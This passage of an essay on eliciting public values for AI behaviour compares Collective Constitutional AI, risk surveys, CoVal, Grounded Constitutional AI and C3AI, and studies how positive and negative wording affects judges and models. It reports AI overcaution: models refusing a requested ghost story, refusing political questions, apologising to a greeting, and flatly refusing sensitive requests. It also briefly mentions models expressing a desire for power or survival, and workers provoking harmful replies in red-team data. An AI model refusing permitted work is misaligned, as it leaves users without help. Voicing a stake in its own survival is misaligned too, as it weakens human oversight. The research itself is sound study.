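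People's worries and policy preferences diverged even more in a 2007 poll in Sofia about the Roma minority. After deliberating, more participants agreed that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" (69%, up from 60%), but far fewer wanted the Roma to live separately (21%, down from 43%). Policymakers therefore cannot infer which remedy people will accept from the fact that they fear a harm.

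A newer poll about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, had broadly similar results. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated in November 2025 in a forum backed by several companies, including Meta and Microsoft. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to riskier uses with safeguards such as requiring the user's final approval. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they preferred agents to ask about their cultural norms instead of guessing from location or language.

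### Criticism first or vision first

Some group discussion formats fix whether people start with harms or goods. In the future workshop, which Robert Jungk developed with Norbert Müllert, participants first criticise the present, then imagine something better without worrying about practicality, and finally work out how to bring some of it about. Facilitators often begin the second phase by turning criticisms into their opposites. A tenant's complaint that "the camera watches my visitors" might become "my visitors come and go as they please".

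This procedure follows Jonas's advice to consult fears before wishes. But it then reverses people's complaints to find what they want, and Jonas warned that the opposite of what people fear most may not be what they most desire. Reversing complaints also can't reveal a good that has no matching complaint. The free imagining that follows is meant to supply those missing goods, but it can do so only if the criticisms haven't already narrowed what people think about.

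In appreciative inquiry, a method that David Cooperrider and colleagues developed for organisations in the 1980s, participants first describe what already works well, then imagine more of it. A group of tenants might begin with the neighbour who always takes in parcels and never get to the landlord who watches the footage.

It isn't clear which order works better, because researchers don't seem to have run the same workshop in both orders and compared the resulting values. The nearest evidence comes from a study of individuals, in which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan (2007) asked people to list their thoughts about a mug before putting a price on it. Owners tended to think first of reasons to keep the mug, while people without one tended to think first of reasons to prefer the money. When the researchers had them list their reasons in the opposite order, the usual gap between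 the two groups' prices largely disappeared. So the order in which people consider good and bad features can change a valuation that economists often attribute to loss aversion.

Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010) varied the order of topics in a deliberative poll near New Haven, Connecticut, to isolate the effect of discussing each one. Half the participants discussed an airport expansion before the sharing of tax revenue between towns, and the other half did the reverse. Discussion had a much larger effect on views about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, than on views about the airport, a well-known local dispute. Neither topic was a harm or a benefit, so the experiment doesn't show which of those should come first. It does suggest that discussion can change people's views most on unfamiliar subjects, where the order may also matter most. An organiser who isn't sure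 which order to use can have half the groups start with harms and half with benefits, and treat any difference between them as a warning that the order may have affected the answers.

### What nobody put on the agenda

A fair discussion can correct a one-sided frame if a participant, the briefing or an expert panellist supplies the other side. It is much less able to correct an agenda that lists only risks or only benefits. Gelauff and colleagues explain that the Stanford platform displays only arguments that organisers have vetted, and that its guidelines bar human moderators from adding outside information. The software can detect which listed arguments a group has neglected and prompt people to discuss them, but it can't prompt them to discuss an argument that isn't listed.

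These limits are useful because a moderator who could add arguments could also steer the group. Participants can still raise their own points and put questions to the experts. But the second survey repeats the questions in the first. If those questions cover only privacy and theft, and a tenant mentions lost parcels and persuades everyone, the landlord's figures won't show it.

In the chatbot poll, how deliberation seems to change people's views depends heavily on which of the eight statements they are asked about. If the organisers had asked the same people only about the five harms, the weekend of deliberation would have seemed to make them slightly more negative about chatbots, whereas asking only about the three benefits would have made them seem clearly more positive.

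Organisers can also take their agenda from somebody else. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado. The poll's proposals came from a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people. The results are therefore useful to legislators weighing such a law, but a participant whose main hope for AI was a cure for a disease had no matching proposal to support.

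To find the missing items, organisers have to ask open questions about both hopes and fears before they write the agenda, and leave space in the final survey for whatever comes up during the discussion. They can also let participants write the statements that others vote on, as the online platform Polis does.

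## What members of the public wrote when asked for an AI's rules

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, asked about 1,000 members of the public what rules a chatbot should follow. They used Polis, which shows people short statements by other participants and lets them agree, disagree or pass. Participants were free to propose mostly prohibitions, but most of the resulting principles describe something the chatbot should do. This doesn't fit well with the view that people find harms easier to specify than goods.

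### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted nonsense. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

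The organisers supplied 21 seed statements because people in the pilots who saw no examples were often confused. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

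Polis then sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns. To find statements that both groups supported, the researchers gave each statement *s* a score for "group-aware consensus":

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. One that 98% of one group and 65% of the other support scores only 0.64, even though more than 80% of all participants support it if the groups are the same size. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so the first statement would pass and the second would fail. The researchers arrived at this cut-off by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution.

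Finally, they merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction for comparing two replies. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The resulting constitution had 75 principles.

Participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. The statements that failed included two seed statements about whether the common good or individual liberty should come first, which failed because the two groups disagreed about them.

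### How the trained model behaved

Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another, in otherwise the same way, on 58 principles compiled by its own staff. The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the company's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The company's model seemed slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which means it would be judged the more harmless of the two in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe this difference as only just statistically significant.

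The public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions of a social bias test, including age, religion and disability. The test measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The improvement for disability may come from a principle about accessibility that the company's list lacked. But the two constitutions differed in content and length as well as in wording, so the result doesn't show that wording principles positively reduces bias. Only tests that reword the same principle can isolate the effect of wording.

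Two of the researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, the public's model answered yes and gave reasons, while the company's model declined to give advice about animal cruelty. The public's model also confirmed more readily that the moon landings were real. But it refused political questions more often, probably because its principles emphasized impartiality so heavily.

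One of the public's prohibitions had an effect its supporters may not have wanted. The constitution required the model to choose the "least scary" response, and the model refused a request for a very scary story about death. The company's model wrote the story. People who don't want a chatbot to frighten them may still enjoy a ghost story they requested, but nobody had asked them about that case.

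Early versions of both models were too cautious for a different reason. One replied to "hey" by apologising for its previous "inappropriate and harmful" responses. Anthropic traced this to the large share of training data about harmlessness, which led the models to put avoiding harm far above being useful, and fixed it by giving that data less weight. The principles in a constitution are therefore only part of a specification, because a developer must also decide how much each kind of example counts.

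### Promoting good conduct and avoiding bad

Both accounts of the experiment report that the public's principles tend to promote desired behaviour, while the company's focus more on avoiding undesired behaviour. A count of the two lists in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* supports that finding. In the table, "most friendly" counts as promoting something good, "least toxic" as avoiding something bad, and "as harmless and ethical as possible" as both.

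| What the principle asks for | Public's constitution | Company's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| More of something good | 42 (56%) | 14 (24%) |
| Less of something bad | 30 (40%) | 33 (57%) |
| Both | 3 (4%) | 11 (19%) |
| Total | 75 | 58 |

Another reader would classify a few principles differently, but not enough of them to close the gap. The gap may not reflect how people think, since several features of the experiment could also have produced it.

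The wording of the invitation probably doesn't explain why people wrote mostly about what an AI should do. "Rules" can be prohibitions or prescriptions, and if anything the word suggests prohibitions. Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* says that the organisers asked people what behaviour they "desired", which sounds more positive, but this is a later description and may not be the wording participants saw. The subject probably mattered more, because people think of a chatbot as something that helps them and so describe good help. If asked for rules for a landlord's hallway camera, the same people might have written mostly prohibitions.

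Huang and colleagues tagged eleven of the seed statements as promoting desired behaviour, nine as avoiding undesired behaviour, and one as neither. They think the seeds made little difference, because only the first few voters were likely to see them rather than other participants' statements. Nine seeds clearly appear in the final constitution, some merged with similar statements, and six of those nine are about avoiding something. Without these nine, the share of principles that promote something good would rise from 56% to 59%. The seeds may still have influenced participants indirectly by showing them that both kinds of statement were welcome.

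The seed statements also allow a small, inconclusive test of Popper's claim that people agree more easily about evils. Six of the nine "avoid" seeds reached the constitution, compared with three of the eleven "promote" seeds. But the researchers had tagged six of the "promote" seeds as potentially controversial, and only one of the "avoid" seeds. Subject matter affects agreement too, since "The AI should not endorse torture" is easier to agree with than a statement about historical injustice, however either is worded. Without the tagged seeds, the figures are six of eight and three of five, which are too close and too small to show anything.

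Merging statements hardly changed the balance between prescriptions and prohibitions. The researchers published the statements they merged. Apart from one group misprinted in the paper, 69 statements became 33, and about two thirds promoted something good both before and after. Rewriting does seem to have turned a prohibition into a prescription at least once, when "The AI should not lie" apparently became a principle calling for the most truthful response.

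Removing duplicates has a larger effect on what the count means. If fifty people had written "don't be racist" and one had written "be creative", each idea could have ended up as one principle. The constitution therefore shows how many different ideas reached the threshold, not how often people thought of them. Even so, the result is surprising if, as Alves, Koch and Unkelbach argue, bad things are more varied than good ones, because a list without duplicates should then contain more harms than goods.

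The way Anthropic wrote its own principles best explains the gap. Its staff drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, principles from other organisations and their own experience with language models. Six of the eight principles based on the Declaration promote something good, but only eight of the other fifty do, and 31 of those fifty are about avoiding something bad. Both models learned helpfulness from human feedback, and the constitution was mainly meant to make them harmless. Engineers writing principles for a model that is already helpful will mostly list the faults they still want to remove.

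So the company's 57% is weak evidence of how readily its staff could describe good behaviour. The comparison is also historical, because Anthropic has since published the much longer constitution by Askell and colleagues. The public's 40% is more informative. It is close to the result of an experiment by Janoff-Bulman and colleagues, in which students who were free to choose and saw no cue of threat began 41% of their sentences with "should not". The match may be a coincidence, but both results count against the claim that people who can write either kind of rule will mostly write prohibitions.

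The public's principles are weaker evidence against the claim that prohibitions are more precise. The public asked for the response with "the most good qualities" and for the one that is "most worthwhile", "most acceptable" or "more convenient", which would give a judge very little help in comparing two replies. Some prohibitions are more specific, such as those against helping with scams and showing users how to harm themselves. But "least nasty" is as vague as any positive principle, and the principle about asking for clarification when a question is unclear is positive and easy to check. The public's main statement on privacy, "Choose the response that least invades privacy", is a prohibition, but it omits nearly everything a developer would need to know.

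### When the question was about risk

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans to complete a sentence about AI safety that broke off after the words "I want to make sure…" The organisers wanted to know which risks the public thought developers should measure and reduce. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", meaning it agreed to consider the results and respond to them.

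Participants saw two statements at a time and picked the one they preferred, and they could add statements of their own. Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that 136 statements remained after moderation, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. Each received a priority score based on how often it won and lost. Participants had written all of the top five. These are the highest and lowest scores, with the statements shortened:

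| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand what AI models are and how they work | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| There are controls for fact-checking and for detecting hate speech and violence | 64 |
| AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| AI should be as tightly regulated as nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI should be as free to speak as people are | 33 |
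| Get rid of regulations and let AI run wild | 20 |

The organisers sorted the statements into fifteen categories. Eleven were types of risk, such as misuse, and four were about how to deal with risk. People completing a sentence about safety had little reason to ask for an AI that is creative, friendly or easy to understand. All three qualities appear in the constitution that a similar sample wrote for Anthropic.

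The three highest-ranked categories for the question about risk were all safeguards: oversight, understanding and governance. Misuse, the highest-ranked type of risk, came fourth. So this question didn't produce a list of prohibitions either. Its wording probably encouraged people to name safeguards, because "I want to make sure…" invites them to say what they want to secure. The question therefore shaped the subject of the answers more than their form, since people responded to a bad outcome by naming an arrangement that might prevent it.

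Concern about overreliance appears in both exercises but led to different results. The winning statement about risk goes on to describe "over reliance" on something people don't understand as "a huge concern". Six participants later discussed this with OpenAI. One, who used ChatGPT daily, compared it with GPS, which has stopped many people from memorising routes, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap". On this basis, the Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies measure overreliance. In the constitution, the same concern became an instruction to encourage users to look at other sources. A developer could use both by measuring overreliance and training its model to follow the instruction.

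A low score means only that people thought other things mattered more, because every comparison must have a loser. A statement about not becoming too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners scored 37, but that doesn't mean people were happy about such attachments. Some statements also fitted the sentence badly. Voters may have disliked "I want to make sure… get rid of regulations" partly because it isn't grammatical.

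The two exercises also used different platforms and voting methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Still, two samples of about 1,000 Americans in the same year would be very unlikely to produce such different lists if they had answered the same question.

### Ranking replies and rating criteria

By 2025 OpenAI had moved away from asking people for rules. The survey for its Model Spec included about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four replies to each prompt, and explained the ranking.

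A reasoning model ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models then proposed changes to the Model Spec to reduce the disagreement.

This method doesn't ask directly about hopes or fears, but it also leaves things out. Participants judged each reply in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. As OpenAI points out, someone could approve of erotica in one conversation without considering how a general rule permitting it might affect children's safety. The researchers also chose the prompts, so harms or benefits outside those prompts were unlikely to come up. OpenAI didn't ask participants afterward whether the proposed changes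 matched what they had meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also contains a more direct record of harms and goods. Participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. A positive rating meant "do this", a negative rating meant "avoid this", and the size of the number showed how much the person cared. After cleaning, the data contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

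Hitzig and colleagues don't report how many of the 15,000 were positive, but they print the full lists for three prompts. On those lists, 27 of the 35 criteria have a positive average rating. But people gave positive ratings to prohibitions too, such as "Avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes", so the sign of a rating doesn't reliably show how a criterion is worded. Many of the criteria also came from the researchers, who showed participants six for each prompt.

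A shorter version of the data keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. To make it, a language model first rewrote every criterion to have a positive weight. For a prompt about universal basic income, participants gave a negative rating to a reply that "hints that those less-well off are lazy". This became "Do not imply that people who are less well off are lazy", which keeps the meaning. Another criterion was harder to reverse. Participants didn't want a one-sided stance, and the short version asks for thorough pros and cons, but a person who dislikes a one-sided answer might be just as happy with a brief one that takes no position. Jonas's warning that the opposite of what people fear isn't necessarily what they want applies here too.

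Unlike the other exercises, this one also tested whether the criteria predicted people's preferences. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. When the criteria gave one reply a higher score than another, a given person preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched about three quarters of the comparisons in the average ranking. They matched individuals less often partly because people disagree with one another, so no single set of criteria can match them all.

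Hitzig and colleagues didn't compare how well positive and negative criteria predicted later choices, but they have published the data, so someone else could. That would test the match between stated values and later choices more directly than any of the experiments on choosing and rejecting.

### Combining general values with particular reasons

People asked for general rules may overlook what they care about in an actual conversation, but they may also miss rare dangers when they judge actual conversations instead. Grounded Constitutional AI, the method that Bell and colleagues proposed in January 2026, takes half its principles from what people say about how AI should behave in general and half from their reasons for preferring one reply to another.

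A language model first turns each answer into one or more general principles. The method then groups similar principles, and the model summarises each group. Finally, the method selects the best summaries from each source. For principles drawn from reasons, it counts how often a principle correctly predicts which reply people preferred:

score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

The extra 9 in the denominator penalises principles that are rarely relevant, which would exclude many principles about harms. Suppose a principle against revealing someone's address applies to three comparisons and is right about all three. It scores 3/12, or 0.25. A principle in favour of detailed answers that applies to 300 comparisons and is right about 210 scores 210/309, or 0.68. The address principle scores lower because few replies in ordinary data reveal an address.

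Most of the harms therefore have to come from the general statements. Words related to safety appeared in 10.7% of the general statements but only 2.5% of the reasons for particular preferences. For fairness, the figures were 11.5% and 0.7%.

Even so, nine of the ten principles in the finished constitution promote something good, such as accuracy, friendliness or clear instructions. The tenth is "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone". None of the ten covers privacy. A limit of ten leaves little room for principles about specific harms, though the method could produce a longer list.

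Bell and colleagues compared this constitution with one that an earlier method had produced from preferences without the reasons for them. All ten of the earlier method's principles were about giving clear, detailed and relevant answers. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the new one for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. All 70 written explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness supported the new one.

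Another 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time and gave the two sets about equal ratings. People noticed what the older list lacked only when they could compare it with another list, much as participants in Bond, Carlson and Keeney's studies recognised objectives they had failed to name. Asking people whether they agree with each rule will therefore not reveal that a rule is missing.

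The missing principles also seemed to affect how a model behaves. Bell and colleagues trained a model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of replies from the model trained on the new constitution and 37% of replies from the other. The two models scored almost the same on standard tests of knowledge and bias. Because ten principles changed at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the one about harm. But the result suggests that a mostly positive constitution can make a model considerably safer, provided it doesn't leave harm out altogether.

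None of these exercises, including the two from 2026, randomly assigned people to write either what an AI should do or what it should never do. A Polis exercise could fairly easily include such a test. Organisers could ask a third group, in neutral terms, to write "rules", use the same seed statements and moderation for everyone, and then show all three lists to new participants. Those participants could say which list left out the most and judge real requests, and organisers could then check which list best predicted their decisions.

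## How positive and negative wording carries through to a trained model

Even with results from that Polis experiment, a developer would still need to know whether a rule's wording affects the model trained on it. In the last stage of constitutional training, only the AI judge reads the rule, so its wording can affect the model only by changing which replies the judge picks. If the judge picks the same replies when told to "choose the most reliable response" as when told to "choose the least unreliable response", the model gets the same training.

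### 185 principles and one judge

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested how well individual principles reproduce human choices. They worked in five steps:

1. They gathered 495 statements about how an assistant should behave, including Anthropic's constitution, statements from the Polis exercise and items from a psychological survey of values. They cut these to 185.
2. A language model rewrote each statement as a principle beginning "Choose the response that", and the researchers corrected about one in nine by hand.
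3. They drew 1,800 conversations from five collections of human preferences. Each had one user message, two replies and a record of which reply people had preferred. A third of the conversations were about avoiding harm, a third about being helpful and a third about general quality.
4. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, acted as the judge. It picked a reply for every combination of principle and conversation, which makes 333,000 picks.
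5. They counted how often the judge's pick matched the human one.

The picks matched 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual principles ranged from 51.1% to 62.5%.

Two of the researchers then labelled every principle as positive or negative, and settled disagreements by discussion. A statistical model gave an odds ratio of 1.27 in favour of positive wording (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.32). An odds ratio multiplies odds, not probabilities, so this does not make a match "27% more likely", as Kyrychenko and colleagues describe it. If negative principles matched human choices 55% of the time, the odds would be 55 to 45, or 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.55, which is a probability of 60.8%, so positive wording would add about 6 percentage points. A 27% rise in probability would take the figure to almost 70%, well above the best principle's average.

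The average gap across all conversations is probably somewhat smaller than even 6 points. The statistical model gives each conversation its own baseline, so the ratio describes the gap within a conversation.

The researchers also didn't reword any principle to test the effect of the wording. They illustrate the contrast with "most reliable" and "least unreliable", but their list has only a positive principle about reliability. The positive and negative principles therefore differ in subject as well as wording. Of the three principles with the lowest match rates, one tells the assistant to be cautious about medical advice and another tells it not to give financial advice. Few people asking about a recipe or a film need either, so the judge had little basis for a choice and came close to guessing. The financial principle would be just as irrelevant to a recipe if it were worded positively,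 as "leave financial advice to professionals".

The researchers' analysis suggests that a principle's topic matters at least as much as its wording. They sorted the principles into six clusters. Compared with guessing, the odds of a match were 86% higher for the cluster on ethics, freedoms and rights, but only 39% higher for the one on neutrality, caution and cultural sensitivity. The ratio between these two odds is 1.34, slightly more than the 1.27 for wording.

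It isn't clear how closely the judge followed the principles. The principle with the highest match rate was about helping users care for people close to them, which can't have been relevant to most of the conversations. Perhaps it led the judge to pick the kinder or more helpful reply. Kyrychenko and colleagues tested the judge on 50 examples they had written themselves. It picked the intended reply 90% of the time when given the matching principle, and 77% of the time when given a principle meant for a different question. They explain the 77% by saying that many principles also fitted the other questions, but a judge that mostly followed its own preferences could equally have produced that result.

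Researchers could test the effect of wording directly, without training a model. They could write a positive and a negative version of each principle, run the judge on the same 1,800 conversations with each version, and count how many of its picks change. If 90 changed, the wording could affect at most 5% of the training examples.

### What the fine-tuned models did

Kyrychenko and colleagues' second result seems to contradict the first. They fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B on 11,230 conversations about harm, using the 58 principles in Anthropic's older constitution. For each principle, the judge then compared the fine-tuned and original models' replies to 300 messages. The fine-tuned model did best on negative principles and worst on positive, abstract ones. Eight of the ten highest win rates were for negative principles, and eight of the ten lowest were for positive ones. The table shows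 examples of both, with the principles shortened.

| Choose the response that… | Researchers' label | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| is least threatening or aggressive | Negative | 62.7 |
| doesn't give an impression of medical authority | Negative | 62.0 |
| is least likely to offend people with a non-western background | Negative | 58.0 |
| is most harmless, helpful and honest | Positive | 57.7 |
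| is most unobjectionable and suitable for children | Positive | 55.0 |
| is least racist, sexist or discriminatory | Negative | 34.7 |
| is most helpful, honest and harmless | Positive | 33.7 |
| is friendly and socially acceptable | Positive | 25.7 |
| puts humanity's good before the assistant's interests | Positive | 24.7 |
| shows moral awareness without being condescending | Negative | 23.3 |

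Among the exceptions, two principles ask for the same three qualities in a different order, and their win rates are 24 points apart. The judge may have given most weight to whichever quality came first. If so, the model had become more harmless but less helpful. Whatever the reason, the gap is as large as many of those between positive and negative principles.

The principle with the lowest win rate is labeled negative, although it also asks for something good. "Unobjectionable" is labeled positive, although it means giving no cause for objection. Swapping these two labels would strengthen the researchers' pattern, making nine of the top ten principles negative and nine of the bottom ten positive. However, four of the eight negative principles at the top are nearly identical warnings about offending people from other cultures, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

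Again, the principles differ in what they ask for as well as in wording. A reply can avoid aggression, medical authority and unfounded assumptions by saying less, but it has to say something to be friendly or to recognise a right to equality. A plain, cautious reply would therefore do well on the first group and badly on the second, even if someone reversed the wording of every principle. However, the model scored 0.42 on a separate test of excessive caution, where lower is better, compared with 0.56 for the original model, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse.

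The training method may also have limited the effect of the positive principles. It could only reward the better of two existing replies, not rewrite them, which Kyrychenko and colleagues list as a limitation. If neither reply showed concern for human rights, training could not reward that concern. Across all 58 principles, the fine-tuned model won only 45.5% of comparisons with the original model, so it was slightly worse by the standards of its own constitution.

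Neither result isolates the effect of wording. They also don't really conflict, because the first is about which principles lead a judge to agree with people, and the second is about which principles describe the changes that training made.

Older evidence also suggests that a positive, abstract principle can work well. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a model on roughly one idea, "do what's best for humanity". The model had 175 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as Llama-3-8B. People who compared its replies with those of a model trained on specific rules against harm found it almost as harmless. It was also much less likely to express a desire for power or survival. Only the largest models could generalise this way, so Kyrychenko and colleagues may have had trouble with abstract principles partly because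 their model was small.

Kundu and colleagues still found that detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms, and they worried that a short principle leaves moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI training with legal interpretation, makes the same objection. The model works out what "good for humanity" means from its training data, which may represent some perspectives better than others. If a landlord told an AI to use the hallway camera "for the good of the tenants", the AI would have to decide whether that meant catching thieves or leaving visitors alone.

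### Asking workers for the more harmful reply

When people do the judging, the question researchers ask them takes the place of the principle. The best-documented case is a set of conversations that Anthropic collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Kyrychenko and colleagues later used this data to measure agreement with people and to train their models.

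In one task, the workers asked a model for help with something and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The first batch contained about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

Whether a worker picks the more harmful or the less harmful reply shouldn't matter for a single pair, but it affected later pairs because the chosen reply became the next step in the conversation. Suppose a worker pretends to be a tenant who wants to know who visits his neighbour. One reply declines and the other suggests watching her door. The worker picks the second as the more harmful one, and the next two replies suggest keeping a notebook and hiding a camera. Training on that pair teaches the model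 that a notebook is less harmful than a hidden camera. The conversation includes no reply that asks the tenant what is bothering him and talks him out of watching her.

Bai and colleagues used the term "hostage negotiator" for a model that could give a sophisticated answer to a harmful request. They wrote that models never learned what such an answer looks like beyond the first exchange, because the conversations kept moving in a worse direction. The models learned from the data only what not to do. A flat refusal was enough to score well on harmlessness, and it was easier to learn than being helpful. Many early models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure.

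This shows more clearly than anything in *C3AI* that a negative question can affect a trained model. The effect arose mainly because the question determined which replies could be compared, rather than because of its wording. The choosing and rejecting experiments couldn't have shown this, because participants' answers didn't change the options they saw next.

The comparison isn't controlled, however, because the two tasks also differed in what workers asked the model to do. A refusal would have been an easy way to seem harmless under either question. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of requests for help, without changing the question. Anthropic later used much the same fix for the over-cautious models in the Polis experiment.

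Bai and colleagues planned to have workers in future work pick the best available reply, even while trying to provoke a bad one. In early trials, however, this positive question confused some workers, who often made mistakes when they had to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful answer.

By December 2022 Anthropic had also developed the constitutional method, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The company still used human judgements of helpfulness, but used human judgements of harm only to train other models for comparison. The choice between the words "most" and "least" now fell to the person who wrote the principles instead of the person who instructed the workers.

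People's choices are also an uncertain standard for comparing principles. When Anthropic's researchers judged some of the same replies, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. So if a principle leads a judge to match human choices 60% of the time, the judge may be doing nearly as well as another person would.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

Some of those human choices may not express a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues revive the idea of a non-attitude, an answer that someone with no opinion on the question gives anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, when he found that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random from one interview to the next.

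A constructed preference draws on real concerns, even if the person might weigh them differently tomorrow. One annotator scored an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. She may have seen it first as balanced and then as evasive, and both views are reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking better questions when preferences are constructed. They suggest discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, because those answers reflect no underlying preference to measure.

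Researchers looked at 44 cases in which someone had given the same reply to the same message ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of carelessness or confusion and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings, and they depend on the researchers' judgement of which subjects a person could plausibly care about. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, which the definition nearly required.

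Nearly everyone will agree with the principle that an AI should "respect autonomy", including people who have never thought about what that would involve. Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing such answers with framing pairs, which are two differently worded versions of the same question. Researchers can give each version to different people, or give both to the same people several days apart. If the answers differ, the wording is probably influencing them.

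The method works only if the two versions really mean the same. By Ghafouri and colleagues' own rules, the wording may change but no information may appear or disappear. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" fail, because the second adds a requirement. But when they discuss constitutions, they offer "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" as logically equivalent, and this pair fails too:

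- An assistant tells a user an obvious lie, and the user doesn't believe it. The assistant has been dishonest but has deceived nobody.
- A user asks for a forged letter from the landlord to show a neighbour, and the assistant writes it. The user knows it is a forgery, so the assistant hasn't deceived a user, but it has helped to deceive someone else.
- A tenant asks whether anyone watches the camera footage. The assistant replies that nobody has watched it today, which is true, but doesn't mention that the landlord watches it every other day. This deceives the tenant, although someone who takes honesty to mean never saying anything false could call it honest.
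- The assistant openly declines to say how long the landlord keeps the footage. It deceives nobody, but people who think honesty includes being forthcoming would want more.

If 95% of people endorsed the first principle and 85% the second, the gap could therefore reflect real differences in what they want. A better pair would be "Tell users only what you believe to be true" and "Do not tell users anything you don't believe to be true". Some readers may still take the first version as a duty to speak up, so researchers should ask a few people what each version requires before using it.

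Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a skilled person could write 1,000 framing pairs in two to four hours, which is at most about 14 seconds per pair. Their example suggests that pairs about values take much longer to write.

### How models follow "do" and "do not"

Limits and quantities are easier to switch between positive and negative wording. "Keep footage for at most 14 days" and "do not keep footage for more than 14 days" mean the same, and anyone can check whether the landlord has complied. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this property in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* to test how language models follow instructions. They gave models 100 short tasks, each with a required word count, and phrased the requirement in several ways. The table shows how often eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, hit the count exactly.

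| Wording, where N is the required number | Exact answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1 |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9 |

The double negative at the top did as well as the plain instruction, and one of the "avoid" versions came close. These three versions, the best of the six, all contain the phrase "exactly N words", and the other three don't. That difference may explain the 10 to 20 point drop that at first seems to come from negative wording.

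Further tests support this. Nine of the models followed the plain instruction 54.9% of the time and the worst "avoid" version 33.8% of the time. When Zhan and colleagues moved the number to the end of a positive sentence, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N," the success rate was 36.7%. The awkwardly structured positive sentence therefore did nearly as badly as the negative one.

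The effect reversed when the task was to reply in JSON, a strict data format. The models succeeded 13.1% of the time with a positive instruction, 16.1% with "do not" and 20.6% with "avoid". Zhan and colleagues conclude that models are sensitive to particular constructions, not to negation in general. The five people who checked the instructions all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, yet the models scored 12 points lower with this version.

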